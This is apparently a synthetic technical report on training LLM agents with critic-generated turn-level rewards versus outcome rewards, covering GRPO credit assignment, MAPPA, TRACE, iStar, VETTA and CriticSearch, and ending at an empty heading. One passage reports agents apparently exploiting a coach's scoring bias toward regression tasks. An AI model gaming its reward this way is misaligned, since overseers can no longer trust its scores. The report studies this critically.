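# Peer critique between LLM agents as dense feedback, compared with end-of-episode success signals

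## What do agents learn from, and what is a peer critique?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. An agent is an LLM that acts over several turns, each time running code or sending a message and receiving a response. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which means they give the agent's attempts at a task numerical scores and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually each attempt gets a single score at the end, based only on whether the task succeeded. Another LLM can instead read the attempt and comment on every turn, which gives far more feedback per attempt, though some of it may be wrong. If that model is about as capable as the agent, its comment is a peer critique.

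### Three agents and a missing file

In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) trained a team of three agents on data-science tasks in the style of the competition site Kaggle. The Data Engineer cleans the raw tables and saves the results as files. The Modeler loads those files, fits a predictive model and saves it. The Analyst loads the model and the cleaned test data, then writes the predictions to a final file, submission.csv. All three agents start as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Li and colleagues trained each copy separately so that it could specialise.

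Now suppose the Data Engineer cleans the data well but never saves X_test.pkl, the file that holds the cleaned test data. The Modeler needs only the training files to fit its model, so it runs without error. The Analyst then tries to open X_test.pkl and gets a file-not-found error, so there is no submission and the task fails. The Analyst did nothing wrong, because the error came from a step the Data Engineer missed before the Modeler even started.

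A turn is one complete output of an agent, such as a block of code, followed by the environment's response, such as the printed results or an error message. An episode is one full attempt at the task. In this pipeline the Data Engineer has at most three turns, the Modeler five and the Analyst two, so an episode has at most ten turns, which is short for an agent episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training distributes credit, gives a typical range of ten to more than a hundred turns, and cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

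*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) defines the state before each turn as the instructions, the task, and every action and response so far. The agent chooses its next action based on that state, the environment responds, and the action and response become part of the next state. The episode ends when the agent takes a finishing action or runs out of budget, and only then does the agent receive a reward. A critic called in partway through the episode reads the state at that point.

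### From a reward to an advantage

An outcome reward is a single number at the end of an episode, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is hard to learn from on its own, because a success on a task that the agent nearly always solves provides little information. Training therefore uses the reward to calculate the advantage, which is how much better an action did than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change.

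Where does the baseline come from? One popular answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the group of attempts supplies its own baseline:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

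If two of eight attempts at one dataset succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. With an outcome reward, GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it, so in a failed episode the careful cleaning code receives the same −0.58 as the turn that left out the file.

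GRPO compares a group of attempts at one task, which is fair only if they all start from the same state. The Data Engineer's attempts do, because it always begins with the same raw tables. But the Analyst starts with the files the other two agents left, and these differ between attempts. Li and colleagues gave this as their reason for avoiding GRPO. They used a related method, REINFORCE++, which compares each action with the whole training batch.

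Credit assignment is working out which turns caused an episode to succeed or fail. For the missing file, a person could do it in seconds by reading the error message and checking who should have saved what, but the formula above doesn't take any of that information as input.

### Scores and words

A process reward is a number assigned to an intermediate step or turn. It can be very crude. For example, *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training agents that search for information, labels each tool call good or bad. Li and colleagues asked a language model to score every action from 0 to 10. Both methods give dense feedback, which means feedback at many points within an episode, usually at every turn.

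A critique is a written assessment of a turn or an answer, with or without a score or a suggested correction, and a critic is a language model that writes critiques. Critiques are distinct from process rewards, although critics often work turn by turn. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, treats the format of feedback (a number or natural language) separately from its granularity (the whole output or its steps). A critic can assess a finished episode without mentioning any particular turn, and a process reward can be a number with no explanation.

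A critique loses detail when it is reduced to a score. In one example from Li and colleagues, a critic reviewed a Data Engineer agent that was preparing medical records for stroke prediction. The agent had created some useful new columns, but it had drawn up its list of columns to process before adding them, so a later step would silently drop the new ones. The critic called this a critical flaw, noted that the agent filled in missing values twice, praised the overall plan, and gave a score of 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Training used only the score, from which the agent can learn that the turn was middling but nothing about the column list. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss as general to process rewards, where the judgment starts out as language and reaches the agent as a scalar.

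In the missing-file example, an outcome reward gives the whole team a zero. The scoring instructions that Li and colleagues wrote for their critic improve on this by telling it to trace the failure. If the error is a missing X_test.pkl, the fault lies with the Data Engineer. But the same instructions assign 2 to 3 out of 10 to code that crashed because of an upstream failure, so the Analyst still gets a low score despite not being at fault. This seems inconsistent with the paper's own account, in which the low score goes to the agent at fault and not to the one that ran into the error.

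### Four places feedback can come from

The oldest source of turn-level feedback is a value network, a model that reads the episode so far and estimates the final reward. If the estimate drops sharply after a turn, that turn was probably a bad one. A good value network would put the team's chances near zero as soon as the Data Engineer finished without saving X_test.pkl, but its estimate would not identify the missing file. Value networks can take a lot of compute. *DeepSeekMath* describes the usual one as comparable in size to the model being trained, which was a large part of the case for GRPO, a method that doesn't need one. Value networks are still used, and *VETTA* (2026) uses a deliberately lightweight one to estimate values for both turns and tokens in multi-turn agents. Reinforcement learning also calls this network a "critic", but below, "critic" always means a language model that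 writes critiques.

A second source is a stronger model. When its verdict or score serves as the reward, it is called a judge; Li and colleagues prefer "coach" for a model that assesses each action in context. Their coach on the data-science tasks was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far more capable than the 4B agents it coached. It also had privileged information, meaning facts that a critic has during training and the agent lacks. Its input included the results of the agents' tool calls and, for the last action of the last agent, measures of how accurate the predictions were. Because this coach had both greater capability and more information than a peer, it is hard to tell which advantage made the agents improve. Li and colleagues expect that weaker models could also coach, with noisier scores, but they did not test this.

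A peer critic has similar standing or ability to the agent it assesses. It may be a teammate, an opponent or another copy of the same model. In the example, the Modeler could be the critic. Its prompt already lists the files in the shared workspace, so it could object that X_test.pkl is missing. (In the actual pipeline, work flows one way only, and the Modeler cannot send the job back.) *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* (Sui and Hooi, 2026) describes a much purer case, with no outside judge or answer key. Several agents with the same weights but different assigned personas each propose an answer. They rank and criticise one another's answers, revise their own, and rank again. A critique receives a reward when the group ranks the criticised answer higher after revision.

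The last kind of feedback is self-critique, in which the agent assesses its own output. *RealCritic* (2025), a test of how well models criticise, separates this from cross-critique, in which a model assesses another model's solution. The distinction is less clear when the critic is a second copy of the same model. Here, the copy counts as a peer if it has its own role and its own conversation, because it is then assessing work it didn't produce. However, it still has exactly the same gaps in its knowledge.

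### Pure peers are rare

Copies of the same model are the easiest critics to obtain, and Tayal and colleagues observe that current practice typically reuses one model both to produce work and to criticise it. But most of this happens while the model is answering a question, and the critiques are then discarded. Sui and Hooi criticise earlier work on debate between models for this, because it used the exchange only to reach a better answer. Research on training mostly uses critics more capable than the model being trained. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that efforts to improve models' critiques had relied on human annotators or stronger models, which left open how to improve the most capable model, since it has no stronger one to learn from.

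Researchers rarely test pure peers as a source of training signals, and much of the evidence about "AI feedback" comes from critics that were stronger than the agent, better informed, or both. The rest of this report labels such results.

Whether peer critique appears to help can depend on which critics are counted as peers. Polezhaev and colleagues let a Qwen3-4B agent ask different critics for advice during text-based household tasks. With no critic, it succeeded 23.8% of the time. With advice from an untrained copy of itself, the clearest case of a peer, it succeeded 20.2% of the time, a difference within the noise. Advice from a stronger model, Kimi K3, raised the success rate to 30.2%, and advice from a copy of Qwen3-4B trained as a critic raised it to 49.7%. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the untrained peer did help, raising success from 10.4% to 16.1%. The claim that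 "critics help agents" is therefore true of only some of these critics, and model size alone does not determine which.

### Help now or a lasting change

A critique can be shown to an agent while it works or used to train it. Suppose the Modeler could tell the Data Engineer that X_test.pkl is missing. The Data Engineer would save the file, the Analyst would find it, and the episode would succeed. But the Data Engineer's weights would not have changed, so it would be just as likely to leave the file out with the next dataset. Tayal and colleagues sort the field by this distinction between feedback during work, which improves only a single episode unless the agent keeps notes, and feedback in training, which changes all later behaviour.

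The second use is to change the agent's weights. A low score for the turn that ended without X_test.pkl makes such endings less likely in every later episode, even when no critic is present. Mistakes in the critique persist too. A wrong remark made while the agent is working can spoil that attempt, but if the critic is wrong in the same direction thousands of times during training, the agent learns a lasting habit.

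The experiment by Polezhaev and colleagues belongs to the first kind, despite the word "training" in its title. The agent's weights stayed frozen throughout, so without the critic it would behave as it did before. They trained only the critic, rewarding it when the agent succeeded after reading its advice. The agent could call the critic as a tool up to three times per episode, and the advice became part of the record the agent read before its next action. A developer can also combine the two uses. Tayal and colleagues sketch a coding agent that revises its work in response to test results and its own critiques, and that its developers later train on the collected successes and failures.

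### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The first definition concerns a shortage of human time and the second a shortage of human ability, so a method can help with only one of these problems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews approaches that include adversarial protocols, training strong models under weak supervisors, rewarding intermediate steps, and breaking a hard evaluation into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Critics might help the human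 supervisor. The hope is that a supervisor can write a useful critique of an answer it could neither have produced nor reliably graded, and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tests this with a weak model in the supervisor's place.

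## What can an agent learn from one success signal per episode?

Outcome rewards are popular because they are hard to dispute. A program checks whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether the code passes its tests. But a weak agent's one reward per episode is almost always zero.

### How much information is in one result?

Information theory measures, in bits, how much a result reduces uncertainty. If an agent succeeds with probability p, one pass/fail result carries on average

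−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information for an agent that succeeds half the time, which is the maximum. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the average is 0.29 bits, and three quarters of that comes from the rare successes. Each failure carries only 0.07 bits because it is the expected result. The transcript of the same episode contains far more information, including error messages and printed output, but an outcome reward uses none of it.

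GRPO makes the shortage worse because it learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each of eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Every reward in such a group equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. Another 28% of groups contain exactly one success, which gets an advantage of about +2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. Larger groups help, but the agent would need 45 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success. On a task the agent solves half the time, all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail in fewer than 1% of groups.

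Results in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) fit this arithmetic. The study trained models to play TextWorld, a text adventure in which the agent types commands to move between rooms and use objects, with a reward only at the end. On a game with four rooms, six objects and an eight-step quest, a model with 1.5 billion weights began at 1% success. At that rate, all eight attempts would fail in 92% of groups of eight. GRPO raised the model's success rate to 2%, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a value network as its baseline instead of a group average, raised it to 59%. A model with 7 billion weights began at 28% and reached 36% with GRPO and 72% with PPO. The PPO result for the smaller model shows that a final reward alone can be enough for an agent to learn a task it almost never solves at first, with a suitable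 training method. The comparison doesn't prove that uniform groups caused GRPO's smaller gains, because the two methods differ in more than their baselines.

### One bad turn among twenty

Suppose an episode has 20 turns and fails because, in the seventh, the agent deletes a file it will need later. The other 19 turns are sound. If only one of the other seven attempts in the group succeeded, GRPO gives every turn in the failed episode the same advantage of −0.38, penalising the sound turns as much as the deletion. Identifying one bad turn out of 20 takes about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20), but a single pass/fail result carries at most one bit, so no method of processing it could identify the bad turn.

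The opposite error also occurs, since a pointless turn in a successful episode gets the full +2.65. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors in agents that search for information. A failed attempt can begin with the right searches, and a successful one can include pages that contributed nothing to the answer.

Agents still learn from such rewards because the errors average out. Sound turns appear more often in successful episodes than in failed ones, so over many episodes their rewards outweigh their penalties, while deleting the file leads only to failures. Longer episodes need more averaging. Zhang explains that the same episode-level number multiplies the update for every turn, so the variance of the whole update grows in proportion to the number of turns. By this estimate, the signal-to-noise ratio for one action is about 100 times worse at 100 turns than in a single-turn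 task. If the signal comes from one decisive turn, averaging out the extra variance would, without other methods, take about 100 times as many episodes. This is a scaling argument, not a measurement, and real agents do better than it suggests. Zhang also attributes to this noise an "echo trap" seen in experiments, in which agents trained on episode-level rewards settle into repetitive behaviour.

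### What does it mean for a turn to cause a failure?

So far "the turn that did the damage" has been obvious. For a real episode it needs a definition, and Zhang's survey gives one based on rerunning the episode:

causal credit of a turn = average of (return after the actual turn − return after a reference turn)

An episode's return is its total reward, which here is just the outcome reward. To measure a turn's credit, an experimenter restores the exact state before that turn twice, once to replay the agent's original action and once to substitute a reference action. Both branches continue with the same agent, time limit and success check. Repeating this many times averages out luck in the rest of the episode.

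To measure the credit of the turn in which the Data Engineer finished without saving X_test.pkl, the experimenter goes back to just before that turn and substitutes one that saves the file. If the team then succeeds 60% of the time instead of never, the original turn has a credit of −0.6. If the substitute also fails to save the file, the credit is zero. The −0.6 would also move closer to zero if the Modeler could notice that the file was missing and create it. A turn's credit therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with and how the team continues afterward.

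Measuring how each turn affected the outcome takes a lot of computation. Analysing 20 turns of one episode, with eight continuations of each actual turn and eight of an alternative, requires 320 partial episodes. Restoring the state at each turn is also difficult. Feeding the same text back into the model does not reproduce the internal state it had when it first wrote the turn, or restore a database that the agent has since altered. Zhang recommends rerunning supposedly identical branches to see how much they differ by chance.

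Could someone read the log instead and work out the credit from that? Zhang proves that in some cases it's impossible, even to the extent of saying whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof, a hidden switch is at 0 or 1 with equal probability. The switch never appears in the log. The agent chooses between action 0 and action 1, its choice always happens to match the switch, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds could produce exactly this log:

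| Hidden switch | Action taken | Result | Other action, world A | Other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | success | success | failure |
| 1 | 1 | success | failure | success |

In world A, action 1 would work whatever the switch's position, and action 0 would work only half the time, so choosing action 1 over action 0 has a credit of +1/2. In world B, the credit is −1/2. The two logs are identical because the worlds differ only in what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Neither more data of the same kind nor a more intelligent reader would help distinguish them.

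The example is deliberately extreme, since it requires a hidden factor that affects both the agent's choice and the result. In many tasks the log contains most of what matters, such as the error message that reports the missing file. But hidden state is common enough in software and on the web that any score computed from a log, including a critic's, is a prediction of credit until someone tests it against reruns.

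### Dense signals computed from outcomes

Several methods use a prediction instead of reruns. They give the agent feedback at every turn without written critique, and their only information about success comes from final results or known answers.

*TRACE* applies to agents that search for a short answer which the trainers already know. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far, and the method measures how probable that model finds the correct answer. The frozen model doesn't judge anything. It serves as an instrument for checking whether the transcript has made the answer easier to predict. The method turns that probability into a gap, which is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant, and then computes

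credit of a tool call = log (gap before ÷ gap after).

Halving the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, wherever it happens. The ratio matters because shrinking a gap from 0.2 to 0.1 nearly settles the question, while going from 5.1 to 5.0 barely changes anything, although the difference is the same. With invented numbers, four calls might score like this:

| Tool call | Gap before | Gap after | Credit |
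|---|---|---|---|
| Search that returns a list of links | 4.0 | 3.6 | +0.11 |
| Open the right page | 3.6 | 0.9 | +1.39 |
| Repeat the same search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Open a misleading page | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.69 |

The credits add up to log (4.0 ÷ 1.8), or about 0.80, which depends only on where the episode began and ended. An agent therefore can't raise its total by padding the episode with extra searches. However, the first search in the table gets only 0.11, even though it found the link to the right page. Tao and colleagues fix this by averaging each call's credit with that of the next two, at weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This raises the first search's credit to 0.50 but gives up the exact guarantee against padding.

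The method then adds the turn credits, at a lower weight, to the usual GRPO advantage. When all eight attempts fail, the GRPO advantage is zero but the turn credits remain, so the agent can still learn which searches brought it closer to the answer. Compared with GRPO on outcomes alone, the average score across four search benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 34.0 for a 4B model and from 32.5 to 38.1 for a 30B model. The gain depends on the settings. On one benchmark where outcome-only training scored 30.0, the best weight for the turn credits gave 35.6 and the highest weight tested gave 31.1. Looking too many turns ahead gave 28.9, worse than using no turn credits. Each variation was trained only once, so small differences between them mean little. The method also needs a compact answer to measure against, which rules out tasks such as writing a patch across several files.

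Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, need only a ranking of episodes. Their method, iStar, trains a second model alongside the agent on pairs of episodes, one better and one worse. Training makes the second model assign higher probability to the actions in the better episode and lower probability to those in the worse one, relative to the agent as it was before the latest update. The reward for a step is then

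β × log (action's probability under the second model ÷ its probability under the previous agent),

where β is a scaling constant. An action scores well if the second model has come to favour it, which tends to happen to actions that keep turning up in better episodes. The mathematics behind this fits only the total of an episode's step rewards to the rankings. Nothing in a single pair determines how to divide the total among the steps, so the division has to come from patterns across many episodes, much as it does with plain outcome rewards. The advantage is that the second model accumulates those patterns, and can apply them to a new episode straight away.

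Liu and colleagues combined iStar with RLOO, a method like GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. Success rose from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a specified product, and from 86.3% to 91.7% on a visual version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The combination also matched the final WebShop score of outcome-only training in roughly half the steps.

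*VETTA* returns to the value network and uses the change in its prediction across a turn as feedback on that turn. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the turn's feedback starts at −0.5. The method then adds the changes from later turns, weighted by about 0.90 one turn later and 0.36 ten turns later, so that the feedback includes a turn's delayed effects. It uses token-level predictions only to redistribute credit within a turn, by subtracting the turn's average advantage from each token's advantage. With a 7B model, *VETTA* reached 95.5% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and 76.0% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO.

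Keeping only the first two of the original model's 28 layers in the value network led to better agents than keeping all 28, and cut the time spent on the value network by about 90%. This weakens the argument for using GRPO, which has no value network, to save compute.

These figures should be compared only within one experimental setup, not across papers. *VETTA* takes its GRPO score on WebShop, 66.1%, from earlier work, while Liu and colleagues trained GRPO themselves from the same base model and got 80.1%, which is higher than *VETTA*'s best result. This 14-point gap between the two GRPO baselines is larger than the gain that either paper reports from denser feedback.

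### Denser is not always better

If a shortage of feedback were the only problem, adding rewards during the episode should reliably help. Two groups tested this using rewards from the game itself, without a critic. Wang and Ammanabrolu used TextWorld with a 7B model that began at 29% success. *VETTA*'s experiments include training a 3B model on Sokoban with several methods.

| Task | Training method | Reward at the end only | Denser rewards |
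|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | PPO | 41% | 29% (a reward every 2.9 steps), 58% (every 1.2 steps) |
| TextWorld | RLOO | 35% | 55% (every 2.9 steps), 55% (every 1.2 steps) |
| Sokoban | GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% |
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% |
| Sokoban | PPO, one value per token | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| Sokoban | PPO, one value per turn | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| Sokoban | *VETTA* | 84.9% | 80.7% |

In TextWorld, the reward scheme of intermediate density erased PPO's entire gain from the final reward but raised RLOO's score by 20 points. In Sokoban, denser rewards doubled GRPO's score but hurt three of the other four methods. The methods that did better with a final reward alone already had their own ways of assigning credit to turns or tokens, so extra rewards may mostly help methods that have none. PPO's TextWorld results don't fit this explanation neatly, because the densest scheme raised its score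 by 17 points. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested on 100 games, so each score is uncertain by about five points, and the Sokoban figures average three evaluations that don't capture how much a second training run would differ.

What a reward measures seems to matter more than how often the agent receives it. On visual Sokoban, Liu and colleagues found that giving RLOO the game's own step rewards raised success only from 85.9% to 87.5%, while their learned step rewards raised it to 93.0%. Finer-grained rewards can also hurt. In their WebShop tests, rewarding each token gave 82.0%, compared with 89.1% for rewarding each whole step. *VETTA* reports a similar drop on WebShop, where a 1.5B model succeeded 59.8% of the time with turn-level advantages alone but 55.0% when token-level advantages were simply added to them. Subtracting each turn's average first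 raised success to 72.8%.

A method can also depend on a feature that some tasks lack. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from identical states in different attempts. This resembles Zhang's restored-state comparison but needs no extra reruns. In *VETTA*'s 7B comparison, GiGPO beats GRPO by 90.2% to 77.6% on ALFWorld, where the agent keeps returning to the same few rooms and objects. On the search benchmarks in *TRACE*, it averaged 26.5 with the 4B model, below GRPO's 29.5. Two searches rarely produce exactly the same transcript, so GiGPO probably has little to compare.

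The clearest success with a richer reward comes from software engineering. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained an 8B model on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks with test suites, where the model scored 4% before training. With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, it reached only 4.2%. With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, it reached 22%. The second reward still appears to arrive once, at the end of the episode, rather than after each turn, but it can take many values instead of two.

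Much of the difference arises because few groups of attempts contain a success. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained with groups of four, so if no more than 4% of attempts pass every test, at least 85% of groups contain no success and provide no learning signal under the strict reward. With partial credit, an attempt that passes three of ten tests gets a positive advantage over one that passes none. The size of the gain is less certain because there were only 25 test tasks and the reported SWE-Gym score is the share of tests passed, which is also what the partial-credit agent was trained on. When Wang and Ammanabrolu replaced the real tests with ones written by language models, the scores were 7.2% and 9.3%, much closer to the strict-reward score than to the score with partial credit from real tests.

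### When the outcome is enough

The best case for plain outcome rewards comes from *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained pairs of agents on puzzles. One agent writes code to solve the puzzle, and the other checks the output and submits the final moves. The original training used dense rewards. In Plan-Path, where the agents must find a route across a grid, most of one agent's individual reward depended on whether its move lay on a shortest path to the goal, which comes close to giving away the answer. Zhao and colleagues then removed the dense rewards, keeping only a reward for solving the puzzle and a check that each output was in the right format.

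| Puzzle | Outcome only | Dense rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Sudoku | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Plan-Path | 89.0% | 93.0% |

Without hand-designed hints, the agents lost at most four points, but the setting favoured outcome rewards. Episodes lasted at most four turns, and a single turn could contain the whole solution, since the agents print complete lists of moves. Before training, the pair solved 16% of the Sokoban puzzles and more than 70% of the other two kinds, so they had successes to learn from. The training method also sampled four candidate outputs from the same state at every turn, scored each one, and compared them, which supplies much of the turn-by-turn comparison that outcome rewards normally lack. The result shows that the hints were unnecessary here, but it doesn't show what would happen over 50 turns with one success signal at the end.

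Agents can also learn from outcome rewards in longer episodes. The search agents in *TRACE* could make up to 60 tool calls per episode, and outcome-only GRPO still raised the 4B model's average from 13.4 to 29.5. Adding dense feedback, in the form of turn credits, raised it another 4.5 points. For the 30B model, the outcome reward added 15.8 points and the turn credits added 5.6, so most of the improvement on these tasks came from the outcome reward for both models.

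An end-of-episode success signal requires some way to check the outcome. Liu and colleagues also tried their method on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which each speaker has a private goal, such as getting a good price. No program can verify success there, so GPT-4o graded each conversation from 0 to 10. In the harder scenarios, with GPT-4o as the other speaker, the score with step rewards was 7.16, compared with a best outcome-only score of 6.68. The paper describes this as a 48% increase, but it is 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 7%. On a task like this, even the final success signal depends on a model's judgment, and so does the measured gain.

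## How can critiques be turned into turn-by-turn rewards?

The simplest way to train on a critic's opinion is to have the critic score each turn and use the score as the reward. The idea predates today's agents. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) had a critic comment on each part of a model's text, then converted the comments into rewards for individual tokens or phrases. According to the preprint, *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), the critic also saw the single reward for the whole text, so it was explaining a known result. The tasks were summarisation, controlling sentiment and avoiding toxic language. The critic was either a stronger model or the same model that wrote the text.

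### From a score to an update

Li and colleagues call their method MAPPA, for "MultiAgent system with Per-action Process rewards from AI feedback". For every action, they show the coach the agent's role, its input, what it wrote, and any printed output or error messages from its code. On the data-science tasks, the coach also gets a list of the files earlier agents saved, so it can trace a crash to its source.

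The coach then gives a score from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues found that this scale worked better than decimals between 0 and 1, probably because ratings out of ten are common in the text that models learn from. For the Analyst, whose predictions a program can check, the instructions also cap the score according to accuracy, so the process reward partly depends on the outcome. For example, the Analyst can get at most 4 if its typical error is more than half the range of the data.

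In the missing-file example on the project's web page, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task* (2026), the coach gives the Data Engineer 3, the Modeler 8 and the Analyst 6. The Analyst's score is higher than the 2 or 3 that the paper's scoring instructions prescribe. The coach needs no reruns to assign these scores, because the list of saved files identifies the cause. It would have no such evidence for a cause that leaves no trace in the log, like the hidden switch in Zhang's proof.

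Training divides each score by ten and subtracts a small penalty if the agent has drifted far from the original model. It then adds up the rewards from that turn to the agent's last turn in the episode, so an early turn gets credit for the good turns that follow it. Finally, it subtracts the mean of these totals across the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation. If a batch contained only the three turns above, the mean would be 0.57 and the standard deviation 0.21, which gives

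- Data Engineer: (0.3 − 0.57) ÷ 0.21, or about −1.30
- Modeler: about +1.14
- Analyst: about +0.16.

The Modeler's turn therefore becomes more likely even though the episode failed. The update applies each turn's advantage to every token in that turn, and a cap removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% at once.

This scoring is fairly cheap. Li and colleagues estimate that one training run on mathematics needs 3,000 to 10,000 calls to the coach, which cost $50 to $150 in total.

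### MAPPA's results and its missing baseline

Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics team in which a Problem Solver drafts the reasoning, a Code Executor checks it in Python and a Verifier gives the final answer. They trained it on 512 past problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coach. They then tested it on 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 32 problems from the slightly easier AMC.

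| Team | Test | Before training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B agents | AMC | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| 1.5B agents | AIME | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| 4B agents | AMC | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| 4B agents | AIME | 49.2% | 66.7% |
| 4B agents, each seeing only the previous agent's output | AMC | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| 4B agents, each seeing only the previous agent's output | AIME | 37.5% | 43.3% |
| 4B agents | Data science | 50.0% | 66.7% |

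Li and colleagues compared the trained team only with the same team before training, not with a team trained on the outcome reward alone. The results therefore can't show whether coaching works better than a final success signal, or even as well. The coach also wasn't a peer, since it was stronger and better informed than the agents.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the table reports the best of many saved checkpoints, which favours lucky ones. The data-science test had six tasks with four attempts each, so the gain is from 12 successes to 16. If training had no effect and every attempt had a 50% chance of success, the team would still get at least 16 successes in 7.6% of evaluations, and it was evaluated 42 times. The noise is smaller if some tasks are reliably easy or hard. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the 4B team's gain on AIME, from 59 to 80 correct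 out of 120 attempts, but it could explain the 1.5B team's gain from 29 to 35.

By the end of training, the data-science team had dropped to 14 successes. It still succeeded on seven of eight attempts at regression tasks, which ask for a number, but its classification successes had fallen back to their starting level of seven out of 16. The coach had been scoring regression work 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than classification work, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this.

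### Labelling each search in hindsight

*CriticSearch* trains agents to answer questions that require several Wikipedia searches, and it includes an outcome-only baseline. After each episode, a critic with fixed weights reads the whole transcript along with the correct answer and labels each search good or bad. In the main experiments, the critic is the instruction-tuned version of a Qwen2.5 model and the agent starts from the base version of the same size. The critic is therefore nearly a peer of the agent, but it has far better information than the agent had.

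In one example, the agent must name the modern country that contains the capital of the civilisation that had several generals named Hanno. Its first search finds Carthage and its second finds Tunisia. It then needlessly searches for the "modern country of Tunisia" before answering correctly. The critic labels the three searches 1, 1 and 0.

The method divides one unit of credit equally among the good searches, so these get 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It then mixes that credit with the usual GRPO advantage:

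advantage of a turn = α × turn credit + (1 − α) × GRPO advantage of the episode.

The *CriticSearch* preprint reports that α = 0.25 worked best out of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, although more weight on the critic made early training faster.

At that setting, the critic can never turn a penalty into a reward, or the reverse, if a group of five attempts contains both successes and failures. If two of the five succeed, GRPO gives each success +1.22 and each failure −0.82 (ignoring a small bonus for correct formatting). In the Hanno episode, the two useful searches end up with +1.04 and the pointless one with +0.92, so the agent still learns to repeat the pointless search, just slightly less. In a failed episode with the same labels, the useful searches get −0.49 and the pointless one −0.61. The critic decides whether a search is rewarded or penalized only when all five attempts end the same way, because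 the GRPO advantage is then zero.

Even this limited influence helped. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for the 7B agent.

| Critic | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 41.8 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| 7B, without the correct answer | 44.9 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B, with the correct answer | 44.2 | 42.8 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 38.4 |
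| 30B, with the correct answer | 46.1 | 43.2 | 20.5 | 40.8 | 37.7 |

A 7B critic raised the 7B agent's average by 3.1 points when it saw the correct answer and by 1.3 when it didn't. The 3B agent averaged 31.0 with no critic, 34.3 with a 3B critic and 36.5 with the 30B critic. The paper concludes that a larger critic gives a better average, but the 7B agent did slightly worse with the 30B critic than with the 7B one. That difference comes entirely from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. On the other three tests, the 7B agent averaged 33.5 with no critic, 34.9 with a 7B critic that didn't see the answer, 35.5 with one that did, and 36.6 with the 30B critic. The larger critic is therefore ahead on those tests, and seeing the answer adds only 0.6 points, compared with 1.8 across all four.

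Some of the improvement may come from longer training. The outcome-only run collapsed after about 400 of 800 planned steps, and its reported score came from the last checkpoint before the collapse. The run with the critic continued to improve.

Even a mediocre critic can improve on the signal it supplements. On 20 episodes that people had also labelled, the 7B critic scored 0.54 for agreement with their labels, compared with 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Estimating each turn's value from reruns scored 0.48, and labelling every turn with the episode's outcome scored only 0.32.

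### How accurate does the critic need to be?

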